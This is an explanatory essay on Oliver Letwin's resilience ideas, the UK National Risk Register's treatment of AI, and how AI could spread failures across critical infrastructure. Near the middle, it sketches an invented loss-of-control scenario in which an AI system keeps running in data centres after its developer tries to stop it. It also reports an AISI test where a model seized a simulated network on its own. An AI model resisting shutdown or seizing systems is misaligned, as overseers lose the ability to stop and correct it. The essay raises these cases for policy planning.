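# Oliver Letwin's Ideas on Systemic Risk and UK Policy on AI and Critical Infrastructure

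## What did Oliver Letwin argue about network failure and national resilience?

Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Conservative politician, was the British minister responsible for national resilience, the country's readiness for civil emergencies, from 2011 to 2016. In his book *Apocalypse How?* (2020), he described what would happen to Britain if its electricity and digital networks failed together. He argued that no defence of those networks can be perfect, so the state should prepare simple ways of getting by without them. The book is about power cuts and solar storms, but it is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems depend on the same networks and British ministers now count AI among the long-term risks to the country.

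Resilience was a small part of Letwin's job. He was mainly David Cameron's fixer, who held the coalition government together, and by his own account he knew nothing about emergencies when he started. *Witness Statement of Rt Hon Sir Oliver Letwin* (Letwin, 2023) describes the reviews he then ran, which covered flooding, cyber-attack, gas supply, space weather and the failure of the National Grid, the country's high-voltage electricity network. Officials had advised him that critical national infrastructure (the power, water, telecoms and other systems whose loss would severely harm the country) was the least prepared area of national life, so he spent many hours questioning the people who ran it. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had come to think this infrastructure "wildly under-resilient", and still did.

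### Networks that depend on one another

Letwin describes modern society as resting on a "network of networks". The danger he has in mind is usually called systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another. Dame Margaret Beckett, a former Foreign Secretary, gave an example when she and Letwin appeared together before the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021). She had once been in charge of preparing for the millennium bug, a fault in the way older computers stored dates. The telecoms companies told her they could guarantee their service if they had water and electricity, while the electricity companies could guarantee theirs if they had telecoms and water.

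A cascading failure is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. In a common-mode failure, by contrast, several systems stop at once because they share a component or a flaw, as when many councils keep their records with one cloud provider and it goes down. How far a cascade spreads depends partly on how much time people have to interrupt it. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems as tightly coupled when their parts affect each other so quickly and directly that there is little time or slack to stop a fault spreading. A shop that can take only card payments, each needing a live connection to a bank, is tightly coupled to the telephone network, while a factory with a month of spare parts is loosely coupled to its suppliers.

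A fallback, such as cash in the till, is a simpler, often analogue substitute that keeps essential services going after the main system fails.

### The night of 31 December 2037

Every second chapter of the book is fiction. Clark (2020), in *Disaster Management in a Crisis*, and Williams (2020), in *Why we are fatally unprepared when crises strike*, reviewed the book as the Covid-19 pandemic reached Britain, and together their reviews outline the story.

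Letwin imagines a Britain in 2037 where nobody uses cash, vehicles run on batteries and public services run on cloud servers. Companies and government have given up older communication systems because these cost money and the new networks seemed robust. At midnight on New Year's Eve, a solar electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from the Sun, knocks out the National Grid, and with it the phones and the internet. In a motorway control room in Swindon, a traffic controller finds his screen blank and has no phone signal to call the IT department. The duty officer at the Bank of England loses his lights, phone and connection at once.

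After that the failures spread to things that people don't usually think of as digital. People cannot pay for food or travel to find it. Financial markets and news broadcasts stop. Emergency crews cannot talk to one another, and hospitals fill up. Councils cannot locate the frail and elderly residents they need to look after, because the lists are on computers and cloud services. Ministers meet in the government's crisis committee, COBR, with very little information and only bad choices. The power is off for five days, and many thousands of people die, a lot of them old or vulnerable.

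These people die from failures at the end of a chain of events that the Sun sets off, and some of those failures could be worked around cheaply. For example, a council with an up-to-date printed list could send somebody to knock on doors.

The trigger in Letwin's scenario is plausible. Williams points out that a solar pulse missed the Earth by a few days in 2012, and that cyber-attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016 blacked out large areas. But those blackouts lasted hours, and the scenario requires one that lasts five days. It also requires a country that has given up every alternative, which Letwin assumes without trying to prove. The scenario is more useful as an account of what would follow a long blackout than as a forecast of one.

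### Two teams, and only one of them uses probabilities

Letwin assumes that defences will sometimes fail, so he proposes two separate teams. A "green" team would defend the networks. It has to use probabilities to decide which attacks to guard against first, because nobody can afford to protect a network against every conceivable one. A "red" team would plan the fallbacks, and in *Apocalypse How?* Letwin tells it to "totally avoid any reference to statistics and probabilities". It would assume that the network has failed and will not come back, work out what would happen to people hour by hour, and look for ways they could survive.

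Clark lists the fallbacks for the blackout in the story: walkie-talkies, analogue phone lines, and details of critical infrastructure kept somewhere other than on a computer. The book also imagines a United Nations convention on protecting networks. Nobody uses a fallback in daily life, so its faults go unnoticed, and Letwin therefore wants planners to work by trial and error. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry about one mundane fault: local authorities hold reserves of back-up diesel, which are fine for council vans but of little use to care workers whose cars run on petrol. Finding such a fault is easier than fixing it, because somebody has to chase the problem every day until the petrol is there.

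In the same evidence, he said that planners should care more about impacts than causes. If all of the country's infrastructure fails, the same people are in danger and the response is the same, whether the cause is space weather or a hostile hacker. A fallback designed around the impact also covers causes that nobody thought of.

A serious objection came up at the same hearing, when Hugo Keith, the Inquiry's lead counsel, listed possible flaws in Britain's pandemic planning. Two of them were an approach that ignored the specific cause and a fixation on the worst case, which may have discouraged anyone from asking how to prevent it. Letwin replied that planners had gone wrong by concentrating on the most likely disease. He said that if they had thought about impacts, they would have seen that almost any dangerous virus calls for testing, tracing, protective equipment and vaccines. That is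 a good answer for fallbacks but a weaker one for prevention, which depends heavily on the cause and which the book assigns to the green team. The cause can also matter to the response. A solar storm passes, but an attacker may still be inside the system when engineers try to restart it.

Ignoring probability is harder to defend, because a government that prepared for every worst case it could imagine would go bankrupt. Letwin complains that treasuries multiply a low probability by a heavy discount for distance in time and conclude that the event is not worth worrying about. The present value of the expected loss from a disaster in a given future year is $pL/(1+r)^t$, where *p* is the chance that it strikes in that year, *L* the loss, *r* the discount rate and *t* the number of years away. If *L* is £400 billion, the middle of the range that Letwin guessed for the cost of Covid, *p* is 1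 in 1,000 and *t* is 30, the present value is about £140 million at the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5 per cent. A fallback that prevented a tenth of the loss would be worth about £14 million, counting only the risk in that year.

The Treasury's method can therefore support Letwin's position, but the result depends on *p*, the probability of the event. If *p* is changed to 1 in 100,000, the £14 million becomes £140,000, and for an event with no track record nobody can tell which probability is right. Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, gave the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee an example from the 2008 financial crisis, when market movements that the models allowed for once in the life of the universe happened twice in a week. The advice to ignore probabilities is sound if it means that a made-up small number should not decide the matter. Taken literally,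 it leaves the red team able to choose between disasters only by the size of the impact and the price of the fallback. Letwin seems to have felt this too. In the book he calls cost-benefit analysis destructive of fallback planning, yet he told the same committee that a new resilience body should commission serious work on costs and benefits.

### The copper telephone line

One fallback of the kind Letwin recommends is being phased out. A traditional copper telephone line carries electricity from the exchange, which has back-up power, so a plain corded phone keeps working during a power cut. A fibre line does not carry electricity, so the equipment at the customer's end needs mains power or a battery. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, is moving its customers from copper to fibre under a programme called Digital Voice.

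In the House of Lords debate *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, Clement-Jones (2023) compared the replacement of copper landlines with Letwin's prologue. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had sat on the committee that questioned Letwin in 2021. He said that the replacement seemed to be going ahead "without any assessment of the impact on national resilience", and that the country appeared to be heading for exactly the emergency in the book. He offered no evidence that an assessment was missing, so his claim is only a suspicion. Either way, once the copper has gone, a household's landline will fail in a power cut unless somebody has supplied a battery, whereas a copper landline could keep working. BT first planned to finish the replacement by the end of 2025, but in May 2024 it moved the date to the end of January 2027.

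### Why governments put it off

Letwin blames such failures on five "doctrines of delay" rather than on stupidity, according to Williams, and each doctrine makes action a little less likely. The first is the "doctrine of the more pressing question". Ministers and senior officials always have something urgent to deal with, and it always takes priority over a risk that seems distant. Another, the "doctrine of the reality of certainty", separates things that will happen from things that only might. An unknown attack at an unknown date sounds speculative, so officials leave it to less senior staff and reserve senior people and money for problems they are sure of.

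Letwin told the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that only the Ministry of Defence would talk to him seriously about things that had not happened yet. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, he got a team of about three officials to watch for viruses worldwide that were heading towards Britain. He suspects that his successors moved them to planning for a no-deal Brexit, though he has no direct knowledge of this. He also described a row that he understood was going on inside government in 2021 over the satellite signals that transport, deliveries and banks use for position and time. Officials had written a strategy for protecting these services, but no ministry wanted to take responsibility for it because that ministry would have to pay.

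Politicians have another reason to keep quiet about fallbacks. A minister who plans for a network to fail is admitting that the billions spent on defending it may not work, and can expect headlines about defeatism or secret plans. In *Apocalypse How?*, Letwin advises ministers to announce the fallbacks in a quiet period, as a second line of protection, because a plan that is already public is harder to turn into a scandal. This might help with the press, but it doesn't address the shortage of money and attention, so Letwin turned to institutions for that.

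### The National Resilience Institute

Letwin calls for a National Resilience Act that would create a National Resilience Institute, modelled on the Climate Change Committee, the independent body that advises Parliament and government on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The institute would have around £4 million a year, about 35 staff and a board of roughly a dozen people appointed for five years. It would look for gaps in the country's preparations and report to Parliament. Its staff would have clearance to see secret papers, so that officials could not shut them out by citing national security. It would have no executive power, which Letwin thinks is an advantage because people who do not have to carry out a plan are freer to criticise it.

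The Institute would also house a "red team" of 20 or 30 experts, which Letwin proposed to the Inquiry, to challenge the government's beliefs about which risks are serious. The red team in the book has a different job, designing fallbacks. Letwin felt the need for challenge keenly after Whitehall had prepared for pandemic flu and got Covid. The team would need to be separate from the officials it criticises, because people who make a nuisance of themselves inside a team damage their careers. Clark quotes a similar point from the book, that people brought in to think the unthinkable either censor themselves or do as asked and are written off by the experts as eccentrics.

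Letwin's best evidence that a body with no power could change anything is the history of interest rates. Chancellors knew they should not set rates to win elections, but they kept doing it until Gordon Brown gave the job to the Bank of England. However, the Bank's committee decides the rate, whereas the Institute could only publish reports and hope that newspapers covered them. The Climate Change Committee is a closer parallel, and Letwin said in 2021 that the cross-party agreement behind it had more or less held, with some fraying. He also admitted that it is difficult to interest the public in crises that are not happening, and his Institute would depend on doing so.

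He also wants at least two large simulations in each Parliament, or about one every two years. Each would rehearse the response to a whole-system emergency, one that affects most of society and government at once, and would involve the armed forces, local authorities and utilities as well as Whitehall. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that there are between five and ten kinds of such emergency. At one exercise every two years, each kind would come up once every ten to twenty years. After a twenty-year gap, hardly anyone who took part in the last exercise of that kind would still be in post.

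Letwin has been inconsistent about whether the UK needs a resilience minister. In June 2021 he told the Lords committee that neither a minister nor a ministry would ever solve the problem, because no resilience minister would have the rank to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister pay for something that was not happening. In 2023 he asked for a full-time Cabinet minister for resilience in addition to the Institute, and said he had been fairly convinced of the need by the time he left office in 2016. In December 2022, between these two statements, the government had published a Resilience Framework in which it promised a head of resilience, a new directorate and a ministerial sub-committee. Letwin wanted somebody senior whose reputation would depend on making other ministers act on it. The Framework explains why a minister might now be more useful, but it does not resolve his earlier objection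 that a resilience minister would lack the rank to secure the money.

Baroness Neville-Rolfe, replying for the government in the January 2023 debate, said ministers had chosen not to establish the independent body and would strengthen the existing arrangements instead.

### The governments he served in

Williams is more impressed by Letwin's ability to plan for a crisis than by his fiction. He also points out that Letwin sat in governments whose decisions may have left critical networks more exposed to the kind of disaster Letwin describes. His example is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Britain later moved to limit. In 2013 Letwin visited Imperial College London to celebrate its planned research partnership with Huawei, and said it was exactly what the government wanted to see.

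One visit to a university is weak evidence about the safety of a telephone network. Beckett gave a better example in 2021, recalling that the coalition had cut the budget for flood defences in 2010, soon after major floods. Letwin agreed with her account and said it took a couple of Christmases in Wellington boots before ministers put more money in. This damages his standing as a critic more than his argument, because a government that had a minister for resilience and still cut spending on flood defences is a fair example of what he criticises.

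### His link to AI policy

Only one document connects Letwin with AI policy. It is *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report on how the UK should prepare for extreme risks, meaning high-impact threats with a global reach. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in June 2021. Letwin was one of several public figures whose endorsements appear at the front, and he called it "required reading for policymakers at all levels". Most of the report's discussion of particular risks is about AI and engineered or natural diseases. The Centre's article introducing the report, *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, lists AI alongside climate change and nuclear war.

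The AI chapter divides the dangers into misuse, accidents and slower changes to society. On accidents, Ord and colleagues observe that the stakes rise as engineers build AI into safety-critical systems such as vehicles and energy networks, a concern close to Letwin's own. They recommend putting AI specialists into government departments to check the systems used in critical infrastructure, and testing AI systems for flaws throughout their working lives. In other chapters, they call for a government red team at £800,000 a year, a revised discount rate and a study of how to make the electricity grid more resilient. Letwin had already argued for or worried about these things, which is enough to explain why he liked the report. His endorsement mentions resilience to extreme risks but not AI.

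Letwin also does not mention AI in his written or oral evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry, or in his 2021 evidence to the Lords committee. The subject would have been relevant there, because Clement-Jones had joined that committee hoping it would address risks from AI. No statement by Letwin on AI has been found elsewhere.

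## How does the UK's National Risk Register treat AI?

The National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the British government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register mainly lists acute risks, distinct events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Since 2023 ministers have treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that wears down security or society over time. AI therefore appears in the register as something that makes other emergencies worse, rather than as an emergency that anyone has to plan for.

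### How officials score a risk

The *National Risk Register* (2023) gives the fullest account of how the UK Government assesses risks. Each risk is assigned to a department or agency, which assesses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have discarded highly unlikely ones. The department estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in five years or, for a deliberate attack, in two. For attacks, analysts weigh the attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability. Experts from inside and outside government then challenge the results.

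Both likelihood and impact get a score from 1 to 5. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
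| 5 | over 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The National Risk Register includes scenarios for unlikely risks. The 2023 edition has one for a ship blocking a major port and another for a dangerous pathogen escaping from a laboratory, and it puts the chance of each below 1 in 500 over five years.

The top score on the impact scale has no upper limit, which matters more for AI. On deaths alone, an accident that killed 1,100 people would score 5, and so would Covid, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The scores are a reasonable way to compare a flood with a train crash, but a disaster can get the same score as one a hundred times larger, and the people most worried about advanced AI are worried about very large disasters.

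### AI's first appearance

AI first featured in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* says that the government took chronic risks out of the main list in the same edition, following a recommendation from the Royal Academy of Engineering. It did so because emergency planners need events they can respond to, whereas governments deal with slow problems through ordinary policy. The change removed the category in which AI might have had a full entry.

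The register gave AI a short passage, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. The government wrote that advances in AI "have a number of implications spanning chronic and acute risks", and gave the examples of more misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. A separate box mostly described what the government was doing, such as hosting the first global summit on AI safety.

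### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government promised a separate process for chronic risks and published the result, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. One of its 26 risks is "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The entry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The register's entry on AI lists many harms. AI systems can make biased decisions, and attackers can corrupt their training data. Criminals can use AI for fraud and to produce images of child abuse. Automation could put people out of work and shrink the income tax base. A diagram in the entry links AI to other risks, two of which are acute. One is cyber attacks, which AI could make more sophisticated. The other is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, because frontier AI might help someone design a bioweapon.

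Nearly all of these dangers come from people misusing AI or from society adjusting badly to it. The entry mentions AI "outpacing safety measures", but it does not discuss loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The diagram also does not link AI to the failure of power, water or telephone networks, although it gives only examples.

A different entry, on the dominance of a few global technology companies, comes closer to Letwin's subject. Officials note there that these companies' wealth helps them to develop AI models, which "concentrates AI risk". If thousands of organisations rely on the same few models, a flaw in one could cause a common-mode failure. Officials do not develop this point further in the analysis.

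The government calls the register a snapshot and plans to replace it before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. According to the AI entry, the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months. At the slower rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in four years, and even at half that rate, 64-fold. Revising the assessment once a Parliament therefore suits slow-changing risks such as soil pollution better than it suits AI.

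### Two questions about loss of control

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios for loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no. He said the government kept all the risks under review, that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it too. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The website Parallel Parliament reproduces his answer on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

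Officials have evidently written such scenarios, so the idea is specific enough to write down. But councils, emergency services and infrastructure companies plan from the National Risk Register, and Jarvis did not say whether any of them had seen DSIT's scenarios.

A second question, to DSIT, was about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply given on 5 March by Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister. He said that many experts take the possibility seriously, and described research by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Such research may make loss of control less likely, but the question was about what departments would do if it happened, and he named no committee, plan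 or official responsible for coordinating a response.

### The 2026 edition

The current register came out on 14 July 2026. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. The register has 95 entries, up from 89 in 2023, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reports seven new risks.

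The guide also names seven: cyber attacks on water infrastructure, cyber attacks on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, "digital resilience failure", interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. (The Cabinet Office also mentions cyber attacks on police systems, which may be its description of the criminal justice entry.) Loss of control is not among them, so the public register still appears to have no such scenario. The classified assessment might, because the government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public version.

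Two of the changes bear on AI. One, "digital resilience failure", draws on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Officials put this risk in the same box of the risk matrix as severe space weather, the trigger in Letwin's story. It is an acute scenario for a common-mode software failure, and a fault in a widely used AI model could cause a similar one.

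The other change is that whenever the departments responsible for the risks update an entry, they must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". In 2023 the government had only said that chronic risks can make acute ones worse.

### What an acute entry would add

The guide's account of a national power cut shows how an acute scenario helps planners. In this scenario, everyone without a generator loses electricity at once and without warning. Water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications fail soon afterwards, and the outage can last several days. A hospital manager can use this to check how many days of diesel the hospital holds and who will deliver more if the filling stations have no power. A council can rehearse the same event with the police and the water company, and find out which of them were relying on the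 others.

The Chronic Risks Analysis entry on "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" gives no start, duration or list of services lost, so nobody can rehearse a response to it. It also has no score that would let ministers compare AI with flooding, and it does not name a department accountable for the risk. The mitigations are examples of existing work, such as AISI's testing, and the government warns that mitigations in the document "may not represent current government policy".

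An acute entry for loss of control might begin with an AI system that keeps running in several commercial data centres after its developer has tried to stop it. This example is invented, and DSIT's scenarios may be quite different, but it raises questions that are better answered before an emergency, as with diesel for the hospital. Who has the legal power to order the data centres to shut down? What else runs in them, and how long could hospitals and banks manage without it?

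There is still a good case for the chronic label. Most of the harm AI does in the near future may come through risks already in the register. A cyber attack on a water company is the same emergency for the people without water whether or not the attacker used AI, and a separate AI entry might encourage the water company to think AI was DSIT's problem. The 2026 rule brings AI to the attention of every department that owns a risk, which a single new entry would not do. The Chronic Risks Analysis also includes a workshop method that organisations can use to write their own scenarios. Its worked example combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cyber security staff.

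Loss of control would also be hard to score. Officials would have to decide whether to treat it as an accident, assessed over five years, or as an attack by something with its own intentions and capabilities, assessed over two. Either way, they would have no past cases to help them estimate its likelihood.

To cover gaps in its list, the government also plans for the "common consequences" that many risks share, whatever their cause. Letwin would recognise this approach. If loss of control took the form of a data centre failure, the plans for digital failure would already cover much of the response. But in an ordinary outage everyone wants the computers back on as soon as possible, whereas after a loss of control the government might need to keep them off. The new rule cannot help here, because it covers only how AI worsens events on the list, and loss of control is not one of them.

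DSIT's scenarios weaken the argument that loss of control is too ill-defined to plan for. The chronic label makes sense for AI's effects on fraud, jobs and misinformation, but it fits loss of control poorly, because that is the one AI risk that would call for its own emergency response. The method does not prevent the government from labelling AI as both a chronic and an acute risk.

### The lesson of pandemic flu

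Letwin considers a risk register useful, but he does not think it can show whether the government has listed the right risk or whether its preparations would work. His evidence is that officials told him to leave pandemic flu out of his reviews because the UK was already well prepared for it, and the pandemic that later came was Covid rather than flu.

The register had placed pandemics in its highest category of risk. The opening speaker in the January 2023 Lords debate on extreme risks recalled official advice that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Planners had based their worst case on flu, assuming that a plan for flu would largely work for any disease that spreads through the air. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that the government stop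 relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk. It also called the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity", a phrase that Baroness Coussins, a crossbench peer, later quoted while leading a new Lords inquiry into resilience.

The government had begun to change its approach before the Inquiry reported. The 2023 register replaced the flu scenario with a more general pandemic, and the 2026 edition gives priority to planning for unknown pathogens, or "disease X". Officials now assume that up to half the population could fall ill, and they put the chance of such a pandemic at between 5 and 25 per cent. The Cabinet Office also points to a new pandemic strategy backed by around £1 billion. These are real improvements, but they came after Covid-19 had exposed the mistakes in earlier planning.

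Letwin has not applied this argument to AI, but it gives reason not to expect much from a single loss-of-control scenario. Experts had records of several flu pandemics to work from and still chose the wrong disease, while a loss-of-control scenario would be a guess about something that has never happened on a national scale. Listing one could do harm if it allowed officials to tell the next minister that AI was being dealt with. It would be safer to write several different scenarios and rehearse them, because an exercise, unlike a register entry, can reveal that a plan doesn't work.

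### The Lords committee's report

Coussins's House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* on 16 November 2026, four months after the new register appeared. The report describes the government as apparently "complacent" and the UK as underprepared. It cites a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI is "supercharging" dangers such as cyber attacks and the making of biological weapons. The register also treats AI as making existing threats worse.

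The committee's main complaint is that most plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and not with a "polycrisis" in which several happen together or one sets off another. It wants a legal duty on companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests. It also wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, as Letwin did in 2023. The criticism is a little harsh on the register itself, because eight of its 95 entries are now linked scenarios and its power cut scenario explicitly includes the failure of other services. It is fairer as a criticism of the plans that departments and companies base on the register.

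Huw Williams's summary of the report for the consultancy SAMI Consulting, *Are we ready?* (2026), describes two recommendations about the register. The government should use it, along with departmental plans and national exercises, to test scenarios in which risks combine. It should also stop treating emerging threats as distant or hypothetical, and include them in its risk assessments, plans and exercises once it has identified them. Williams presents the second as a general rule and does not connect it with AI. But DSIT has already identified loss of control as a risk, so if ministers accept the rule, they will have to explain why loss-of-control scenarios should stay in a separate register.

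## How could AI cause or spread failures in critical infrastructure?

AI could cause a failure in critical infrastructure by making a bad decision or by helping an attacker, and it could spread one by linking companies that would otherwise fail separately. The danger depends partly on what people let the AI do. If a program only advises an engineer, the engineer can catch a mistake before anybody loses power, but there is no such check when a program shuts a valve or blocks a payment by itself.

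### Where AI is in use

There seems to be no public list of the AI systems in British infrastructure, and evidence about them is patchy. Most known uses are advisory. POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, described in 2026 how AI can predict equipment failures, look for software flaws and summarise cyber incidents for security staff. Water companies use AI to search for leaks, and hospitals use it to help doctors read brain scans.

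Finance and energy have gone further. Banks' fraud systems stop suspicious payments without waiting for a person. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024, three-quarters already used AI. Fifty-five per cent of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Energy companies use "edge AI", which runs on local equipment instead of in a distant data centre, to optimise how they produce and distribute power. POST does not say how often those systems act without a person's approval.

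The 2024 figures are probably too low by now. Narayan (2026) warned in an October ministerial statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were becoming more autonomous and that organisations were using them more widely.

### Many customers, one supplier

Infrastructure companies buy much of their computing from the same few firms. According to POST, large American technology companies have about two-thirds of the European cloud market. In the 2024 financial survey, three companies made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, and another three made up 44 per cent of the AI model providers. A fault in Amazon's cloud service in Virginia disrupted British banking apps and the tax authority's website in October 2025. Oliver Neuberger, who leads a cyber security practice at the consultancy Accenture, told the National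 Resilience Committee that moving to the cloud reduces some risks but concentrates others (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that three utilities each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that half of each utility's risk comes from an AI supplier that all three use, and that they all stop if it fails. The chance that all three fail is

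$$P = s + (1-s)q^3$$

where *s* is the chance that the supplier fails and *q* is the chance that a utility fails for reasons of its own. Both are about 0.005, so *P* is about 0.5 per cent. That is some 5,000 times higher than before, although each utility's own risk is still 1 per cent.

When one water company fails, its neighbours can send tankers, but they can't if they have all failed too. A regulator that checked the companies one at a time would not notice this danger. It might even think things had improved, because the chance that at least one utility fails in a given year drops from about 3 per cent to 2 per cent.

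The example assumes that every supplier failure stops every customer. If each utility had a separate fallback that worked nine times out of ten, all three would go down in only one in a thousand supplier failures, and the chance of losing all three would fall from 0.5 per cent to about five in a million. This calculation only holds if the fallbacks are separate, which they would not be if all three utilities planned to hire generators from the same company.

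Parliament has considered more direct remedies. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records a proposal to limit how many customers in one sector could use the same company to run their IT. In June 2026, MPs rejected a requirement for a government strategy on reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

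Limiting how many customers a supplier can have could push utilities towards less reliable suppliers, since the big ones may be big partly because they are reliable. If using smaller suppliers doubled each utility's risk of failure to 2 per cent but kept the failures independent, the chance of losing all three utilities at once would be only eight in a million. But ordinary outages would be twice as common, and customers would notice those first.

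### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Companies that use different suppliers can still share a flaw. Banks, hospitals and utilities, for example, rely on many of the same cryptographic methods to keep messages secret and to check who sent a command. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the two AI developers separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

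The Record (December 2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. The two companies also said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, so operators could switch to those.

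This is a real common-mode flaw, but so far it has not caused a known failure, and operators have some time to fix it. Some will need longer than others, because a website can often change its cryptography with a software update, whereas an old controller in a pumping station may need replacing. POST reports that 28 per cent of the public sector's IT was "risky legacy" technology in 2024. Neuberger had advised companies in April to make their encryption easier to swap because of the threat from quantum computers, and the same preparation would help here. But an electricity company cannot tell from the announcement which of its equipment is affected until somebody names the algorithms.

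### Faults that move faster than people

Infrastructure already contains machines that act before anyone can intervene. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm and a gas power station dropped off the grid at almost the same time. Automatic equipment then cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the network. Electricity was back within an hour, but the railways were disrupted for much longer. One type of commuter train had shut itself down when the grid's frequency dipped, and drivers could not restart some of them without a technician.

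No AI was involved, and the automatic disconnection worked as intended. Speed is often the reason to automate. Engineers can write down the rule that a disconnection switch follows and test it in advance, but it is harder to predict what a trained model will do in conditions unlike its training data. If many operators use the same model, it may also make the same mistake in many places before the staff at any of them understand what is happening.

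The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It gives no example from infrastructure, and the evidence for this mechanism still comes mostly from older kinds of automation.

### AI-assisted cyber attack

The evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger. Neuberger told the Lords committee that AI has automated much of the research for an attack, such as finding out what software a company uses or how its staff write emails. Attackers can now send a convincing message to every employee, not just the chief executive.

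Michael Brunton-Spall, deputy director of the Government Cyber Unit, told the same hearing that in an AISI test Anthropic's Mythos model had taken control of a simulated network by itself. He pointed out that the network was deliberately vulnerable, and said the model did not seem to find new ways into well-secured networks. That reassurance has since become less convincing, because by December AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography that its designers had missed.

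Most attackers will not need advanced techniques to disrupt critical services. An attack on one NHS supplier in June 2024 led hospitals to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to POST. The hospitals' own defences made little difference because the attack hit their supplier. AI makes it easier to attempt similar attacks on many suppliers at once, including those too small to have much of a security team.

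### Losing the people who could take over

Letwin's fallbacks need people who know how to use them. British air traffic control had such people in August 2023, when a single flight plan crashed the software that processes flight plans. The back-up system ran the same software on the same flight plan and crashed too. Staff entered the plans by hand, at about 60 an hour, a small fraction of the normal rate. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, but planes kept landing safely.

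If a company uses AI to replace staff, fewer people will be left who can intervene when a system fails. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects AI to displace workers gradually and to leave "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course".

The staff who remain may also get worse at the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The drop appeared within months. The study was observational, so another change at the clinics may have caused it, and the result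 may not apply to control rooms. Even so, a utility could keep all its staff and find that they could no longer carry out its manual procedures, unless it made them practise.

### Data centres and the grid

AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run. As Pendleton and colleagues point out, data centres need power, water and telecoms, while the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. Beckett's telecoms and electricity companies depended on each other in the same way. A grid operator that runs its forecasting software in the cloud might lose access to it during a blackout, when the software is meant to help.

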